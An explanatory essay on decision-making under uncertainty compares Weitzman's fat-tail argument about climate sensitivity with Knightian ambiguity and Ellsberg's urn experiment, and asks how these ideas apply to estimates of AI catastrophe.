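# Fat tails or ambiguity: how to treat uncertainty about AI catastrophe, compared with climate sensitivity

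## What fat tails and ambiguity are

Climate sensitivity is the long-run global warming, in degrees Celsius, that a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause. Nobody knows its exact value, but it is a quantity on a familiar scale, where 6 °C is a good deal worse than 3 °C. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by artificial intelligence. People usually discuss it as a single event that either happens or doesn't, so an estimate of 5 percent describes how likely the event is rather than how severe it would be.

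AI catastrophe and climate change both raise the question of how much to give up now to avoid a ruinous outcome that may never happen. The economist Martin Weitzman gave an influential answer for climate in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). He argued that a small probability of extreme warming can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, because probability falls so slowly as warming gets more extreme. He described a distribution with this property as having a fat tail.

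Ambiguity is the older idea that nobody can assign probabilities to some dangers, and it may describe AI better than fat tails do. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) argues that such cases exist, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that AI may raise some of them. The two ideas are easy to confuse because either can lead to the conclusion that nobody can rule out the worst, but a person can accept one and reject the other.

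### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution divides 100 percent of probability among the possible values of a quantity. Its upper tail is the part above some high threshold, and the tail's most important property is how fast the probability above the threshold shrinks as the threshold rises. The table compares two invented distributions. One is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred at 0. The other follows a power law above 5, so each time the threshold doubles, the probability above it falls by the same factor, here a factor of 4.

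| Chance of a value above | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 15 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 180 |
| 20 | 1 in 42 billion | 1 in 320 |

At 5 the two agree exactly. At 20 they differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

Weitzman calls a tail thin if its probability falls at least exponentially, as in the normal distribution or any distribution with a hard upper limit, and fat if it falls more slowly, as in a power law. The formal test uses the moment generating function, the average of e^(tX) for a quantity X and a positive number t. For a fat upper tail, that average is infinite however small t is. So if damage grew exponentially with X, even at a very low rate, the average damage would be infinite.

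The tail can matter even when damage grows more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that harm equals the square of the quantity in the table, so that a value of 10 means 100 units of harm and a value of 20 means 400. Under the power law, values between 5 and 10 add about 1.7 units to the average harm. Values between 10 and 20 add the same amount, as do values between 20 and 40 and every doubling after that, so the average is infinite. Under the normal distribution, values between 10 and 20 add about 0.06 units, and all values above 20 together add roughly a hundred-millionth of a unit. An analyst can therefore cut the normal distribution off at 20 with almost no effect on the average. Weitzman points out that there is no general assurance that this is safe with fat tails.

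A fat tail alone does not make the extremes dominate, because that also depends on how harm grows with the quantity. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal, has a fat tail by Weitzman's definition, but if harm equals the square of the quantity, the average harm is finite.

The standard theory of choice uses averages like these to compare options. Utility is how much an outcome matters to the person choosing, which need not be proportional to money. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by a single set of probabilities. Under the theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

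Suppose a household has $100,000 and faces a 1 percent chance of a fire that would leave it with $10,000. Its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its wealth, so each further dollar matters less than the one before. Utility is 5 at $100,000 and 4 at $10,000. Without insurance, the household's expected utility is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 4 = 4.990. A policy that costs $1,500 leaves it with $98,500 whether or not there is a fire, for a utility of 4.993. The household should therefore buy the policy, even though the average loss from fire is only $900.

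If the chance of fire is half a percent instead, the expected utility of going without insurance is 4.995, and the household should decline the insurance. The break-even point is a chance of about 0.66 percent. If the household knows only that the chance lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1 percent, it cannot use expected utility to decide until someone supplies a single number.

### When there is no single distribution

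An insurer can supply a probability for house fires, but the economist Frank Knight was interested in cases where nobody can. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) separated several ways of arriving at a probability. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die can be calculated, so there is no need to throw it hundreds of thousands of times to check. The chance of a fire can't be calculated this way, but records of many similar buildings show what proportion burn. Similarly, champagne bottles burst during production at such a steady rate that producers can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can use neither method, because his situation is too unusual to group with others, so he can only form an estimate.

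Knight reserved "risk" for measurable cases such as the die, the buildings and the bottles, and used "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's position. He allowed for every gradation between a well-kept insurance table and a judgment about a unique case. Every case has something in common with others, so it can usually be compared with some loose class of them.

In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that probability concerns what it is reasonable to believe on given evidence, and that such probabilities often have no numerical value. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, connects this with later work that represents beliefs as intervals, such as 10 to 40 percent, instead of single numbers. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and that life expectancy was only slightly so. About the prospect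 of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years, he wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

It is less clear what anyone should do differently because some uncertainty can't be measured. Knight wrote that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when a single case is at issue, though people often cite him in support of special rules for unmeasurable dangers. He thought that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Keynes likewise observed that the need to act makes people behave as though they had calculated the probabilities. A catastrophe that can happen only once looks like a single case, so Knight's work supports a separate decision rule less than his reputation suggests.

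Frank Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage, inferred probabilities from a person's choices. Someone who would bet on an event at odds of 2 to 1 against gives it a probability of about one third, whether or not there are any statistics behind it. This is called a subjective probability because it measures a person's degree of belief. Savage proved that if someone's choices obey a short list of consistency rules, those choices can be described as maximising expected utility with a single set of subjective probabilities. On this view, any consistent person assigns a probability even to the prospect of war, and most or all of what Knight called uncertainty becomes risk.

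Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation (and later the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers), doubted that reasonable people do obey those rules. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms*, set out a test with two urns. Each holds 100 balls, red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. The player makes two choices:

- a bet that pays $100 if a ball from the known urn is red, or the same bet on red from the unknown urn;
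- a bet that pays $100 if a ball from the known urn is black, or the same bet on black from the unknown urn.

People usually prefer the known urn both times, but no single probability can explain those choices. If *r* is the player's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, preferring the known urn for red means that *r* is less than one half. Preferring it for black means that 1 − *r* is less than one half, so *r* must also be more than one half, which is impossible. Some people prefer the unknown urn both times, and the same argument applies to them with the inequalities reversed.

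The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to think that these people are simply making a mistake. One argument for this view is that the player could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn. The chance of winning would then be half of *r* plus half of 1 − *r*, which is one half whatever the urn contains, the same as for the known urn. Ellsberg ruled this out by fixing the colour in each choice. He also reported that some people, including Savage, kept to their preferences after thinking the matter over. This does not prove the preferences rational, but it makes it hard to put them all down to carelessness.

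Ellsberg called the player's situation ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the evidence does not single out one probability. The term covers what other writers call Knightian or deep uncertainty. There are two ways to represent what the player knows about the unknown urn.

The unknown urn might hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible mixes, each with its own probability of drawing red. Keeping all 101 without weighting them gives a set of priors, which is the collection of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. The average winnings from a $100 bet on red then range from $0 to $100, depending on the prior, while for the known urn they are exactly $50. Decision rules other than expected utility differ mainly in how they handle such a range.

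Alternatively, the player could give each mix a weight, say 1 in 101. That is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over what the probability of an event is. Knight had noticed something similar in business, where people form an estimate and then estimate how likely it is to be correct. Averaging over the weights gives a predictive distribution for the next draw, here 50 percent red and 50 percent black. For a single bet, the unknown urn is now no different from the known one, and the ambiguity is gone. (The urns still differ over several draws. If the first ball goes back in, the chance of two reds in a row is 25 percent from the known urn and 33.5 percent from the unknown one.) So it matters a great deal whether the player has any grounds for the weights. Equal weights are an assumption, and the experimenter has said nothing to support them.

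Neither representation captures unawareness, which means not knowing which outcomes or mechanisms are possible, as opposed to not knowing their probabilities. Suppose someone draws a green ball from the urn. All 101 priors assigned probabilities only to red and black, so keeping all of them would not have helped. Sunstein's definition of Knightian uncertainty excludes such cases because it concerns outcomes that people can imagine but cannot assign probabilities to. Knight did mention them briefly, as events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

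### Having one without the other

A fat tail is a feature of a probability distribution's shape, while ambiguity is the lack of a single distribution. They are separate properties, so a quantity can have either, both, or neither.

The number of reds in 100 draws from the known urn, with each ball put back, has neither ambiguity nor a fat tail. The odds are known exactly, and the count cannot exceed 100, so the tail is thin. A $100 bet on the unknown urn is ambiguous because the evidence does not fix the probability of winning, but its tail is thin because the player can never win more than $100.

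The St Petersburg game has a fat tail but no ambiguity in Knight's or Ellsberg's sense. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every tail before the first head. Every probability is known. For example, the chance of winning at least $1,024 is exactly 1 in 512. But the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink, and this fat tail makes the average prize infinite.

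Now suppose the coin is bent, and the evidence leaves open any chance of tails from 40 to 60 percent. The average prize is $6 if that chance is 40 percent, and infinite if it is 50 percent or more. The distribution of prizes has a fat tail under every prior in the set, but its average is finite under only some of them, so this game has both fat tails and ambiguity.

Climate sensitivity may be like the bent coin. Weitzman got his figures for extreme warming by treating 22 published studies as equally credible and adding a rough allowance for further feedbacks, and he called the results "most definitely not based on hard science". He also argued that ignorance about a distribution is a cause of fat tails. If he is right, fat tails and ambiguity will often occur together, but evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other.

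Does the fat-tail argument apply to AI catastrophe, when the figures people give are mostly personal judgments about the chance of a single event? If it doesn't, because the AI case is one of ambiguity, does it follow that people should use some rule other than expected utility to make decisions about AI?

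## The upper tail of climate sensitivity

Most published estimates of climate sensitivity peak between 2 and 4.5 °C, with a long tail of small probabilities for much higher values. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) traced this shape to the way warming amplifies itself.

### How feedbacks produce the tail

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change. These feedbacks alter the warming, which then drives further feedback.

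The feedback gain, *g*, is the warming that feedbacks contribute for each degree of total warming. (This is Weitzman's name for it. Roe and Baker call it the feedback factor.) Total warming is then the original 1.2 °C plus *g* times the total, which rearranges to:

sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.65, the first 1.2 °C of warming causes another 0.78 °C, which causes another 0.51 °C, and so on. These shrinking steps add up to about 3.4 °C.

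Nobody knows *g* exactly. In one group of climate models that Roe and Baker drew on, water vapour and related changes contributed an average of 0.31 to *g*, clouds 0.22, and snow and ice 0.09, for a total of 0.62. The cloud contribution varied most between models. To show the effect of this uncertainty, Roe and Baker gave *g* a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of the model results.

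| Feedback gain | Position in the distribution | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | two standard deviations below the mean | 2.0 °C |
| 0.52 | one below | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 | mean | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 | one above | 5.5 °C |
| 0.91 | two above | 13.3 °C |

Equal steps in *g* produce larger and larger steps in sensitivity, because the formula divides by a number that is approaching zero. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a range of possible warming that extends further above the central estimate than below it.

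Under this normal distribution, there is a 3.8 percent chance that *g* exceeds 0.88, which gives a sensitivity above 10 °C. About a tenth of that probability comes from values of *g* at or above 1, where the formula fails because it divides by zero at 1 and gives a negative sensitivity above 1. Physically, such values would make each round of warming at least as large as the one before, so the warming would never settle. Roe and Baker call these values unphysical, and the long, fairly stable history of the Earth's climate counts against them. Without them, the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C is about 3.5 percent.

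This tail is fat by Weitzman's definition, and very heavy. At extreme values, doubling the threshold only halves the probability of exceeding it, so the average sensitivity is infinite. That result comes entirely from values of *g* just below 1, which have some probability only because a normal curve never quite reaches zero. If *g* could not exceed 0.9, sensitivity could not exceed 12 °C and the tail would be thin. Roe and Baker acknowledged that the extreme tail followed from their choice of a normal curve. The feedback formula is therefore a good reason to expect a long upper tail, but a weaker reason to think that the tail is fat in Weitzman's sense.

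They also assumed that *g* stays the same as the planet warms. When they included two known ways in which it changes, the effect was like lowering *g* by only 0.01 or 0.02. Removing the lopsidedness would take changes about 25 times as large.

Their most discouraging claim was that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of sensitivity. This is true of moderately high values. If researchers cut the standard deviation of *g* from 0.13 to 0.10, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C falls only from 20 to 18 percent. But the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 6 to 2 percent. Halving the standard deviation to 0.065 would also reduce the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C to 10 percent.

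### How the estimates have moved

In a 1979 report, the American meteorologist Jules Charney suggested a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity. He relied largely on the first two global climate models, which gave 2 °C and 4 °C (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020, *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out*). The report did not state how likely the true value was to lie within the range.

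The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, later attached probabilities to ranges of sensitivity. In 2007 it judged that sensitivity was "likely" between 2 and 4.5 °C, meaning a probability of at least 66 percent. In 2013 it went back to 1.5 to 4.5 °C, because estimates from observed warming were near 2 °C while climate models gave higher values. Roe and Baker had correctly predicted that the 2013 range would be much like the 2007 one.

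Weitzman was interested in the probability of sensitivities above 4.5 °C. For each of the 22 studies behind the 2007 range, he took the value that sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding. He calculated an average of 7 °C, so he put the chance of exceeding that at about 5 percent. He put the chance of more than 10 °C at about 1 percent after looking over the tails of the distributions, without a formal calculation. One study's 5 percent value was infinite because its method set no real upper bound, and he replaced it with 8.2 °C, which lowered the average. Weitzman noted that the IPCC's report also lowered the average, because some of its curves stopped at 10 °C regardless of the original results.

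He then used the feedback formula to allow for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost. Earlier research suggested that this would add about 0.067 to *g*. A sensitivity of 7 °C corresponds to a *g* of about 0.83, and the addition raises the 7 °C to about 11.5 °C. The same addition raises 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Weitzman rounded these temperatures down, giving a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. Because these figures include the effect of the released gases, they describe a broader quantity than climate sensitivity and are not comparable with the other figures in this section.

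Averaging the 22 studies treats them as competing estimates, which is a poor way to use them if they draw on different evidence. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. If one line of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C, and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C, together they show that it is between 3 and 4 °C. Weaker evidence combines in the same way. If three independent lines of evidence each support 6 °C only a tenth as well as 3 °C, their average also supports 6 °C a tenth as well, but together they support it only a thousandth as well.

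Sherwood and colleagues combined three lines of evidence in this way:

- the physics of individual feedbacks, from observations and detailed models;
- the warming since the industrial era began;
- the climates of the distant past, especially the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (Sherwood et al., 2020) estimated effective sensitivity, which approximates equilibrium sensitivity by extrapolating from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide instead of waiting thousands of years for the climate to settle. The median was 3.1 °C, with a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The 66 percent range for equilibrium sensitivity was slightly wider, at 2.6 to 4.1 °C.

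The strongest evidence against very high climate sensitivity came from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was roughly 3 to 7 °C colder than today. If the climate were extremely sensitive, the ice sheets, dust and low carbon dioxide of that time should have cooled it more. Warming since the industrial era began does much less to rule out high values, because air pollution has offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases and nobody knows exactly how much.

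For the effective sensitivity to exceed 4.5 °C, all three lines of evidence would have to be wrong in the same direction. Clouds would have to amplify warming more than satellites and detailed models suggest. The second condition is that either pollution has cooled the planet by nearly the largest plausible amount or feedbacks will strengthen a good deal in future. The third is that either researchers have greatly overestimated how much ice sheets and dust cooled the planet during the ice age or the climate responds much less strongly in cold conditions than in warm ones. Sherwood and colleagues still gave a sensitivity above 4.5 °C a 7 percent chance in their main calculation.

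The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC's "very likely" range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which implies about a 5 percent chance that sensitivity is above 5 °C. Weitzman had read the earlier studies as implying a 5 percent chance that it is above 7 °C.

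### The dispute since 2024

Researchers still disagree about the central value of climate sensitivity. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent estimates. Skeie and colleagues (2024) estimated about 2.2 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.6 to 3.0 °C. Hansen and colleagues (2025) argued for 4.5 °C because the Earth has been reflecting less sunlight, which they attribute partly to a strong feedback.

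Both central values fall inside the IPCC's very likely range but outside its likely range, and they imply very different tails. If 4.5 °C were the middle of the distribution, the chance of exceeding 5 °C would be far more than 5 percent.

Air pollution is a large part of why climate sensitivity is hard to estimate. Its tiny particles, called aerosols, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. The observed warming could result from weak aerosol cooling and a low sensitivity, or from strong aerosol cooling and a high one.

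Allan and colleagues estimate that by 2019 human activity had added a net 2.72 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. About 0.79 watts of that was still warming the oceans, land and ice. The planet had warmed by about 1.07 °C and was losing an extra 1.93 watts to space, which balanced the rest. That is 1.8 watts for each degree of warming. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts, so by this rough energy budget, balancing it would take about 2.2 °C of warming.

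But the 2.72 watts is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, with a range of 1.96 to 3.48. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 1.6 °C at the high end of that range and 3.6 °C at the low end. An equal error in either direction therefore moves the answer up by 1.4 °C but down by only 0.6 °C because, as in the feedback formula, the uncertain quantity is in the denominator.

The budget also assumes that the climate will keep responding as it has so far. In recent decades the cooler parts of the Pacific have warmed little or not at all, and this has probably affected clouds in a way that held back global warming. If the pattern changes, the eventual warming could be greater than estimates based on the record. Sherwood and colleagues give this as the main reason high sensitivities are harder to rule out than low ones.

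Boardman and colleagues themselves estimated the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year for about 70 years. It is lower than equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean is still warming at that point. Across 31 climate models, they found that models with more warming since about 1980 also tended to have a higher transient response. They used this relationship and the observed warming up to 2024 to estimate the real-world response at 1.81 °C, with a 90 percent range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C.

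Adding the record warm years of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly, and the result is close to the IPCC's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C for the same quantity. This is evidence against the climate models that warm fastest, but weaker evidence against a high equilibrium sensitivity, because some of the warming that would distinguish a sensitivity of 3 °C from one of 5 °C may not appear for centuries.

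### Where judgment enters

Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes's rule, which starts with a prior distribution, the probabilities an analyst assigns to the possible values before considering the evidence. The analyst multiplies each value's prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that value were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The choice of prior still matters for climate sensitivity because there is not yet enough evidence to outweigh it.

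Treating all values as equally probable gives different results depending on whether they are values of the feedback gain or of climate sensitivity itself. If every feedback gain from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the formula gives a 12 percent chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C. If instead every sensitivity from 1.2 to 20 °C is equally probable, the chance is 53 percent. Both priors look neutral, but the second makes such a high sensitivity more than four times as probable before any evidence is considered.

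The difference can remain after the evidence is taken into account. Roe and Baker noted that their formula is equivalent to starting with all feedback strengths equally probable, which gave the 3.5 percent chance of more than 10 °C. If the same normal curve represents how well the evidence supports each value of *g*, but the analyst starts with all sensitivities up to 20 °C equally probable, the chance becomes about 23 percent. If the upper limit is 50 °C, it becomes about 40 percent. Sensitivities of 20 °C and 50 °C both mean that *g* is just below 1, so the evidence cannot distinguish well between them, and the result depends heavily on the upper limit the analyst chooses.

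Frame and colleagues argued in 2005 that a uniform prior on sensitivity is the right way to represent ignorance about it. Sherwood and colleagues preferred a uniform prior on the feedbacks. They pointed out that, in their model, making all sensitivities equally probable means assuming from the start that the feedbacks tend to offset one another. Learning about ice would then change an analyst's beliefs about clouds, even without new observations of clouds. This is a good objection, but they still kept the uniform prior on sensitivity as a test of their results.

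They also tested the effect of leaving out some of the evidence or allowing for larger surprises in it. The table shows, for some of these calculations, the value that sensitivity has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

| Calculation by Sherwood and colleagues | 5 percent chance of exceeding |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 4.7 °C |
| Fatter tails for many of the inputs | 4.9 °C |
| Without the evidence on feedback physics | 5.2 °C |
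| Uniform prior on sensitivity | 5.7 °C |
| Without any evidence from past climates | 6.4 °C |
| Uniform prior on sensitivity, without feedback physics | 6.9 °C |

Giving the inputs fatter tails made little difference, because one surprising result counts for less when other evidence contradicts it. But this holds only if the surprises are independent, and a shared error could affect two lines of evidence at once. Sherwood and colleagues thought a misunderstanding of the Pacific warming pattern might do this, though a preliminary calculation suggested the effect would be modest.

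They considered the last case in the table too extreme to be plausible, since it would mean discarding much of what is known about the physics of climate. Among the variations they did consider plausible, the sensitivity with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded was at most 5.7 °C, and the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C was at most 18 percent. This spread is much narrower than in the invented example, where changing the prior alone moved the chance of exceeding 10 °C from 3.5 to 40 percent. The chance of a high sensitivity is still uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

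The IPCC has to make similar judgments, and it reports them on two scales. The likelihood scale defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" as 90 to 100 percent. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. In 2021 the IPCC had high confidence in the 2 °C lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence in the 5 °C upper end.

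The 5 percent chance of exceeding 5 °C is therefore less secure than the corresponding figure for the lower tail, but "medium confidence" is not a measure of how far off it might be. The true figure could be 3 percent or 10 percent, and the IPCC gives no weights to such possibilities, so there is no second-order distribution to average over.

### Two tails with the same 5 percent

Even if we knew that climate sensitivity has a median of 3 °C and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5 °C, most of the tail would remain undetermined. A lognormal distribution fits these figures, but so does a distribution that follows a power law with exponent 3 above 5 °C, where doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 8.

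| Chance of a sensitivity above | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 5% | 5% |
| 7 °C | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 8 °C | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| 10 °C | 0.005% | 0.6% |

At 8 °C the two distributions differ by a factor of about 15, and at 10 °C by more than 100. Both tails are fat by Weitzman's definition. A third distribution could put the whole 5 percent between 5 and 6 °C and so have a thin tail. The IPCC's very likely range is compatible with all three.

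Climate sensitivity is a single unknown number, so researchers cannot estimate its tail by counting frequencies, as an insurer could eventually do with large losses. They can only ask whether a sensitivity of 8 or 10 °C fits what they know about physics and past climates. The ice age evidence suggests that it does not fit well, which favours the lighter tails. But much of the evidence comes from conditions similar to today's or colder, and Weitzman quotes a warning from a commentary in *Science* that a world 4 °C warmer would be so unfamiliar that it is hard to say where the warming would stop.

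The choice of tail can determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis. If harm grows with the cube of sensitivity, the average harm is finite under the lognormal and infinite under the power law, even though both have the same median and the same chance of exceeding 5 °C. Weitzman argued that when there is too little evidence to determine the tail, that ignorance is a reason to expect the heavier one.

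## How not knowing a distribution makes its tail fatter

Weitzman based this argument on a common problem in statistics. A quantity follows a normal distribution with a known average, but its spread (standard deviation) is unknown and must be estimated from only a few observations. He showed that accounting for the uncertainty about the spread can produce a fat-tailed distribution, even though the quantity itself has a thin tail.

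### Estimating the spread from a few observations

Suppose the average is 0 and we estimate a spread of 1 from nine observations. If the spread really is 1, the chance of a value above 4 is about 3 in 100,000. But a spread of 2 could also have produced those observations, with about 6 percent of the likelihood of a spread of 1, and a spread of 3 could have done so with about 0.3 percent.

Larger spreads make extreme values much more probable. If the spread is 2, the chance of a value above 4 is 2.3 percent, about 700 times the original 3 in 100,000. A spread below 1 would lower the chance, but by at most 3 in 100,000. Averaging over the possible spreads therefore raises the chance of an extreme value.

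To take this average, the analyst needs a prior distribution for the spread. Weitzman used priors that weight a spread *s* in proportion to 1/*s*^*k*, where *k* is a number the analyst picks. A larger *k* puts less weight on large spreads. He chose this form so that the conclusions would not depend on the units of measurement.

When *k* is 1, the predictive distribution for the next value is a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one for each observation. It is close to the normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

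| Chance of a value above | Normal, spread known to be 1 | Student-t, spread estimated from nine observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 26 |
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 90,000 |

Far out in the tail, doubling the threshold divides the Student-t probability of exceeding it by about 512, or 2⁹. The tail is fat because the probability falls as a power law.

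More observations help, but they help least with the most extreme outcomes. With 100 observations, the chance of a value above 4 falls to about 6 in 100,000, only twice the figure for a normal distribution, but the chance of a value above 8 is still about 1,800 times the normal figure. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) offers the intuition that past data can reveal the middle of a distribution fairly well but contain few or no examples of the rare events in its tail.

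Weitzman relied on a proof by Michael Schwarz that the result holds for a wide range of starting distributions, not just the normal curve. Even a uniform distribution, in which every value between two hard limits is equally likely, produces a power-law tail if nobody knows how far apart the limits are.

The fat tail depends on the prior. Weitzman's priors give some weight to every spread, however large. If the analyst were certain that the spread could not exceed 3, the averaged distribution would have a thin tail, because every normal curve in the average would have a spread of 3 or less. The fat tail therefore comes partly from scarce data and partly from the analyst's refusal to set an upper limit on the spread.

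### Why a safe unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable

Weitzman then applied this to the world's consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change. He set today's consumption at 1 and treated the logarithm of future consumption as the quantity whose spread is unknown. Each one-unit drop on this scale means losing 63 percent of the remaining consumption.

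He also needed a utility function. Marginal utility is the value of one extra unit of consumption, and it is higher for people who have less. Under constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility rises by the same proportion whenever consumption falls by a given proportion. A coefficient, η, sets how steeply it rises. With η equal to 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much, and at 1 percent of today's consumption an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much. (The household with the logarithmic utility function in the fire insurance example has an η of 1.)

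Expected marginal utility is the average of these values over all possible futures. It measures how much consumption people should be willing to give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future, before any discount for time.

With η equal to 2, each one-unit drop in the natural log of consumption multiplies marginal utility by about 7.4. If the log of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the probability of lower values eventually falls much faster than marginal utility rises, so average marginal utility is finite. Under the Student-t, the probability falls only as a power law, which is eventually slower than marginal utility rises, so the average is infinite. This is true for any η above zero, and discounting the future doesn't change it, because any fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

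Suppose that nine observations suggest a spread of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 10 percent of consumption. As consumption falls below its median, the contributions to the average at first get smaller, and they start to grow only when consumption is below 1 percent of the median. The infinity therefore comes entirely from futures in which people have lost more than 99 percent of what they would otherwise consume, and nobody has any data on such futures.

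### The bound that makes it finite

Weitzman did not think society should pay an infinite price for anything, so he made the average finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die and things cannot get worse. To choose that level, he used the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. For people who consume $50,000 a year, that is 100 times their annual consumption.

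Weitzman calls this ratio λ. He took 100 as a rough figure for an individual life, but thought λ was presumably much higher for civilisation or for life on Earth. If η is 2, minimum consumption is 1/(1 + λ) of today's level, which is about 1 percent if λ is 100 and about 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000.

The dismal theorem is that, for any finite number of observations, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ increases. The theorem does not give the expected marginal utility for any particular λ. The table gives some values for an invented case in which η is 2, median future consumption equals today's, and the estimated spread on the logarithmic scale is 0.5. Today's marginal utility is 1, and there is no discounting.

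| Evidence about the spread | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread known exactly | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nine observations | 2.2 | 2.5 | about 400 |
| Three observations | 24 | about 540 | about 59 million |

Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the answer when there are nine observations, but multiplies it by more than 20 when there are three. The bound can dominate the result only if there is little evidence about the spread or λ is enormous.

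Critics often object that no real quantity is infinite. Weitzman replied that cutting off the distribution, changing the utility function or choosing a different prior removes the infinity but "does not eliminate the underlying problem". The infinity becomes a finite number that may be very large, and its size depends on an assumption for which there is little evidence.

In his example, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. With η at 2, society should be willing to give up 33 percent of its consumption to remove that chance if λ is 100, 83 percent if λ is 1,000, and 98 percent if λ is 10,000. The example has a single catastrophe with a stated probability, so it shows that a high enough value on survival can justify enormous sacrifices without a fat tail or uncertainty about the spread.

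Weitzman's reply is good when the evidence is thin, but the table shows that it does not apply everywhere. He accepted this, writing that people should judge the theorem's relevance case by case, and should neither abandon cost-benefit analysis because of it nor treat λ as just another number to plug in.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, argued that the theorem holds only under strong assumptions. In Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he set out what it requires:

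- the distribution of consumption must have a sufficiently fat tail towards zero;
- people must be sufficiently averse to risk, given how fat that tail is;
- consumption must be able to approach zero, and marginal utility must have no upper limit as it does.

He thought the last of these led to absurd conclusions. If an asteroid might reduce consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, a society with this kind of utility function (and η above 1) should pay whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive. This is a strong objection to an unbounded utility function, but Weitzman's minimum level of consumption already answers it, because with a finite λ, deflecting the asteroid is not worth $10 trillion if the probability is small enough.

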